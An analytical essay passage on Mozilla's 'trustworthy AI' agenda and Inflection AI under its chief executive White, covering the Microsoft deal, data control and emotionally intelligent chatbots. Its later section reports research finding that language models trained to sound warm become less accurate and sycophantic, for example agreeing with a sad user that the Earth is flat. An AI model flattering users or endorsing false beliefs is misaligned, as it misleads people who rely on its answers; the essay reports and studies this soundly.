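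Their objection depends on a distinction between trust and reliance. A lift that breaks down inconveniences the people who rely on it, but a friend who breaks a promise wrongs the person who trusted them. Software cannot make a commitment or deserve blame for breaking one, so on this view it can be reliable but never trustworthy. Talk of trusting AI may also draw attention away from the people who build and sell it.

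Mozilla's phrase "demonstrably worthy of trust" partly addresses this objection because it requires evidence that trust is deserved, whereas a company's marketing may only try to make users feel trust. Ricks and Surman themselves warned against such "trust washing". Their accountability principle also applies to companies, which Bryson wanted to hold responsible.

The paper contains a possible reply to Metzinger, because the Foundation defined AI to include "the social actors involved in maintaining those systems", and those people can be trustworthy in the ordinary sense. But this broad definition makes "trustworthy AI" ambiguous, since it could mean a sound product, an honest company or both. Metzinger's point about language is therefore still valid, though it hardly affects Mozilla's practical proposals. Nearly all of them would work as well if Mozilla had called for reliable products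 and accountable companies.

More seriously, the definition does not specify what counts as a demonstration or who should judge it. DeepSpeech's flattering 2017 test result shows how a demonstration can mislead. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report published a month before Mozilla's draft, addressed this problem by proposing ways for outsiders to verify developers' claims, such as independent audits.

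In the McKinsey interview *Mozilla’s Mark Surman*, Surman preferred a comparison with cars. He rejected the idea that trust and profit conflict, pointing out that Volvo had made its name through safety. The example also supports Bryson. Drivers can depend on a car because engineers test it and the law makes its manufacturer responsible for defects, so nobody needs to regard the car itself as trustworthy.

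### The agenda since 2020

Mozilla moved towards building AI products after chatbots became popular. In March 2023, Surman and Draief (2023) announced Mozilla.ai, a start-up that would develop open-source, trustworthy AI. The company planned to start with tools that added a "trust layer" to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Mozilla invested $30 million, according to ITPro's *Inside Mozilla's mission to champion 'trustworthy' AI development*. According to Mozilla's staff biographies, the company now also works on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

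The Foundation reviewed its progress in February 2024. In *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, Surman, Bdeir and colleagues (2024) kept the four routes but judged that AI had become more closed and concentrated since 2020. They reported that consumers still lacked mainstream products that gave them a real choice. They also put more emphasis on open-source software and wider access to the market, which they called "key ingredients" of agency and accountability. White is not among its authors or contributors.

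The report's summary drops "demonstrably worthy of trust" from its definition of trustworthy AI. The definition instead describes technology built and deployed in ways that support accountability and agency and advance well-being. This wording avoids some of the difficulty of applying the idea of trust to machines, but it also removes the explicit demand for proof.

Surman and colleagues addressed extreme risks more directly than the 2020 paper had. They called themselves "AI realists", in contrast to both unrestrained optimists and people who feared for humanity's survival. They argued that tackling present harms through openness would reduce both everyday and catastrophic risks. Some people considered open models a security risk, and Surman and colleagues replied that criminals could abuse closed models too. That is true, but it does not show that the risks are equal. A company can cut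 off a customer who misuses a closed model, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

In 2025 Mozilla appointed a chief technology officer for open and trustworthy AI. In January 2026 the Foundation and its subsidiaries announced that they would put their entire $1.4 billion reserve into what Surman called a "rebel alliance" for trustworthy AI. This account comes from *Trustworthy AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article, so the claim that they committed the entire reserve should be treated with some caution. The alliance aims to offer an open-source alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic by 2028, with all the main software that developers need to build AI products. The reserve is a one-time sum, roughly 70 times the $20 million a year that Surman cited in 2020.

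## White's statements on trust as head of Inflection AI

In March 2024, a month after the Mozilla Foundation reviewed its AI agenda, White became chief executive of Inflection AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman had founded the start-up in 2022 and released its chatbot, Pi (short for "personal intelligence"), in 2023. The founders wanted people to confide in Pi as well as ask it questions.

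### The Microsoft deal

White became chief executive because his predecessor, Suleyman, was leaving for Microsoft. Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024), published on 19 March, announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would start a consumer AI division there and that Inflection would concentrate on customising models for businesses. The announcement mentioned no other departures, but Microsoft had hired almost the entire team, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the decision on the deal by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property and paid for a promise that Inflection and its shareholders would not sue over the hiring.

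A year later, in the March 2025 Tech Brew interview *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year*, White said, "There was no acquisition." He said Inflection was still independent and Microsoft had licensed its code without gaining access to any user's information. The only departure he mentioned was Suleyman's.

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct, and it defines an enterprise by its business activities, whichever company owns them. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only "bare assets", because employees had resigned one by one and Inflection had kept Pi and the ownership of its technology. The Competition and Markets Authority answered that chatbot technology quickly goes out of date without the people who develop it, so their shared know-how is the core of the business. With the team and the licence, Microsoft could continue Inflection's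 consumer work. The regulator therefore treated the deal as a merger, but cleared it because Pi had too few users to put much pressure on its rivals.

White was right that Microsoft did not buy Inflection, but he left out the part of the deal that mattered most to the regulator. His account also fits poorly with his other claim to Tech Brew, that training very large models depends on knowledge people pass on to one another and that Inflection was among the few companies that had it. Most of the people with that knowledge had gone to Microsoft, which agreed to lend some of them back to support Inflection during a transition. White had since hired new leaders and may have rebuilt some of the expertise.

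### Control of models and data

White's first policy for Pi's users let them download their conversations. In August 2024, White (2024) wrote in *The Future of Pi* that Inflection believed in "giving users control of their data", and linked this to its status as a public benefit corporation. The files were in a searchable plain-text format under a permissive licence, according to Data Phoenix's *Inflection AI announces data portability capabilities and usage limits*.

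Inflection's non-profit partner in the project, the Data Transfer Initiative, argued in *An inflection point for personal AI portability* (2024), however, that such downloads are no substitute for portability, which also requires a shared format and other companies willing to build tools that import it. Until both exist, people who leave Pi can keep a record of what they told it, but a new chatbot may not be able to use that record to continue their conversations.

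Inflection gave business customers much more control. Later in 2024 it launched Inflection for Enterprise, a system that adapts a model to a company's own documents, policies and tone. Intel, whose chips the system used, said that each customer alone owned its adapted model and could run it on its own computers. White's slogan for this was "You own your own intelligence", according to HumanX's summary of a podcast interview recorded before its March 2025 conference. He gave Tech Brew the example of a wealth management firm that could not let data leave its network.

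Private hosting is the most concrete of White's answers to the problem of trust, because it reduces how much the customer has to trust Inflection. A firm that runs the model on its own machines does not have to rely on Inflection's promises about data, and it may be able to keep using the model if Inflection changes direction again. This benefits the firm, but an employee who talks to the model must trust the employer instead. Pi's users have neither protection, since they can copy their conversations but not the model. Private hosting also does not make a model's answers more accurate.

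### Public benefit status and trust

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Inflection had this status before White arrived. In *An Inflection point*, the post that introduced Pi, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) said the law required them to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and its stated purpose. That purpose includes improving "human well-being and productivity" and respecting individual freedoms. They called the legal form "a modest step in the right direction" that did not fix every limitation of ordinary companies.

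White made a similarly limited claim in the Tech Brew interview. He said that trust takes a long time to earn and seconds to lose, and that the structure "gives people a way to at least ask us, 'Why should we trust you?'" He imagined users also asking how they could know Inflection would not abandon them.

Pi's users had good reason to ask that, because two founders and most of the staff had left the product a year earlier despite the company's public benefit status. Pi stayed online, though, and White cited the decision to keep offering it free as an example of that status in practice. He added that Inflection also learned from how people used Pi, so the decision had a commercial purpose too. The status may have made it easier for White to defend keeping Pi, but a conventional company could have made the same choice.

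White's remarks concern trust in a company, so Bryson's and Metzinger's objection to trusting software does not apply to them. He did not specify what evidence would answer the user's question. He did not mention Mozilla or use the phrase "trustworthy AI" in the interview, his first post as chief executive, his later post about the HumanX conference or his statement in Inflection's July 2026 announcement. His usual terms are "empathetic" and "human-centered" AI.

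### General AI and agents

Several large AI companies aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people across most intellectual work. White told Tech Brew that Inflection would not join the race to build systems with 500,000 or a million processors. "I think it's a distraction for us," he said. He was more interested in building things that "augment people and augment organizations".

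White's words "for us" described a choice about what to design, and he did not argue that general AI was impossible, distant or dangerous. The choice also suited Inflection's circumstances. The Competition and Markets Authority had found that even the original team would have struggled to win customers from larger rivals and achieve its plans. White said Inflection was still training new models, some larger than its earlier ones.

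White was also sceptical of the fashion for AI agents. When colleagues called something "agentic", he would ask what they meant. The word could describe software that watches a person's screen and copies what they do, a batch of scheduled tasks, or programs that deal with one another on behalf of different people. White said that software that worked by reading the screen was impressive but succeeded only 40% of the time. He expected it to improve as speech recognition had, but wanted something that already worked.

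His interim solution was a partnership with UiPath, a company whose software automates office tasks. A language model is probabilistic, so it may respond differently to the same request each time. UiPath's part of the system is deterministic, meaning it always follows the same steps. With an expense claim, for example, the language model might read the receipt and choose a category, while UiPath's software checks the spending limit and files the claim.

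Suppose a task has ten steps and a language model gets each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors. It completes the whole task correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If the model handles only the first step and fixed software performs the other nine without error, the success rate is 95%. However, the fixed software cannot detect a misread receipt, so it will still file the wrong claim if the model makes that mistake.

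### Emotional intelligence

White has most often said that AI needs emotional intelligence, or EQ, as well as the reasoning ability he calls IQ. Inflection uses EQ to mean a model's ability to read context and feeling and respond supportively. In his first post as chief executive, *Redefining the Future of AI*, White (2024) wrote that the company had "hands down, the world's top empathetic Large Language Model". Four months later the Competition and Markets Authority reported that it knew of no objective criteria for measuring a model's EQ, which left no agreed way to confirm the ranking.

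The regulator's inquiries also cast doubt on the commercial value of Pi's EQ at the time of the deal. Competitors did not see it as a serious threat, and potential business customers identified nothing that made Inflection's models more attractive than those of established suppliers. But after White took over, he told Tech Brew that many customers cared about conversational intelligence, because a model that produces a "book report" helps people less than one that talks through a problem with them.

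White explained the idea more fully in a *HumanX* post that appears to date from 2026. He wrote that Pi tracks more than 88 emotional states during its conversations with a person, and he called EQ a matter of basic design rather than an added feature. He said the goal was for AI to know the user well enough to be useful, not to reflect the user's personality back "sycophantically".

White presents EQ mainly as something that makes a chatbot useful, but it could easily affect trust as well. People tend to trust someone who seems to understand them and wish them well. That trust is justified only if the chatbot's advice is also good, and an understanding manner is weak evidence of that.

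### Does warmth make a model less accurate?

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether a friendlier manner reduces accuracy. They had another model rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five language models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on tests of general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

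The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. The increase ranged from 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine, and averaged 7.43 in a statistical model. The abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models and conditions. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels low says the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original model corrects the claim.

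Any additional training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the five on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. The title of the 2025 preprint was less cautious than the later one, stating that warmth "makes them less reliable".

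In October 2026 a second group disputed the explanation. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites. If warmth were the main problem, the first version should have stayed close to the untrained model's accuracy. These are the percentages of correct answers on two of the tests that both groups used:

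| Test and model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Misconceptions, Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| General knowledge, Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| General knowledge, Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| General knowledge, DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |

Training on the original replies hurt performance considerably, even without added warmth. Shi and colleagues attributed this to a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual test questions. Warm replies lowered scores further only for Llama and Qwen on general knowledge, by four points each.

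The two results may be compatible. The second study used almost ten times as many conversations, and at least two of its models were small, with about 8 billion parameters each. The cold-style models in the first study were much larger. Small models may lose accuracy after almost any retraining, which would hide the effect of warmth. The original replies also came from an older version of ChatGPT, so copying them could have made newer models worse.

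Another experiment by Shi and colleagues gives some support to the original concern. They built a smaller training set that resembled the test questions, which removed most of the general damage. But consistently warm training still lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%. When the training used a warm tone only for emotional support, and a direct, firm or professional tone elsewhere, Llama scored 42%.

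That finding is fairly encouraging for White's approach. A system that reads context well should be able to tell when to offer comfort and when to correct someone plainly, which is roughly the aim his HumanX post describes. But neither group tested Pi, and White's post gives no accuracy figures for it. Avoiding excessive warmth also does not solve the whole problem. Shi and colleagues found that two models still gave sycophantic answers 89% and 77% of the time under the best of their prompts. A review, *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), cites a study in which 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, so agreeableness is common even in models not specially trained to be warm.

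### Dependence and Inflection's return to consumers

Accuracy is only one concern about a companion-like chatbot. People may also come to depend on it or use it in place of friends. Tests of a model's answers cannot reveal these problems, because they appear in how people behave over weeks or months.

White spoke most directly about the dangers of companion chatbots when he talked to Tech Brew about Character.AI, a company whose users chat with artificial characters. He said it "had some really bad incidents" that were bad for people and for the AI industry, but he did not specify them. He used the incidents to argue that public benefit status lets a company make choices that are better for society. He did not describe any safeguard in Pi that would prevent similar incidents.

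Inflection had evidence of very heavy use by August 2024, when it limited the number of messages that free users could send. White told Axios (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024) that some people were sending "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time. He discussed this use in terms of the computing power it used. The limit may have interrupted some unhealthy use, but Inflection designed it to save processing power. It was Hoffman, still a board member, who addressed the worry about isolation, saying in an interview published by Fortune (2025) that Pi steers people back towards their friends.

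By 2026 that idea had become part of a product. On 21 July, while White was still chief executive, Inflection AI (2026) launched a research programme, Inflection AI Labs, and its first experiment, Pi Journeys. The experiment helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or caring for a relative, and takes account of their contacts and relationships. The company also updated Pi's voice and memory and added reminders, to-do lists and shopping. In the announcement, White said he wanted AI that "brings you closer to the people in your life".

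VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* presented Pi Journeys as a response to fears that AI deepens loneliness. The product is supposed to aid memory so that people keep up with family and friends instead of talking to the chatbot in their place. Inflection could test this by giving it to a random half of volunteers and comparing how often each half saw other people over several months. Its announcement instead reported a survey of what consumers want from AI, including help from a coach, a chef or a DJ.
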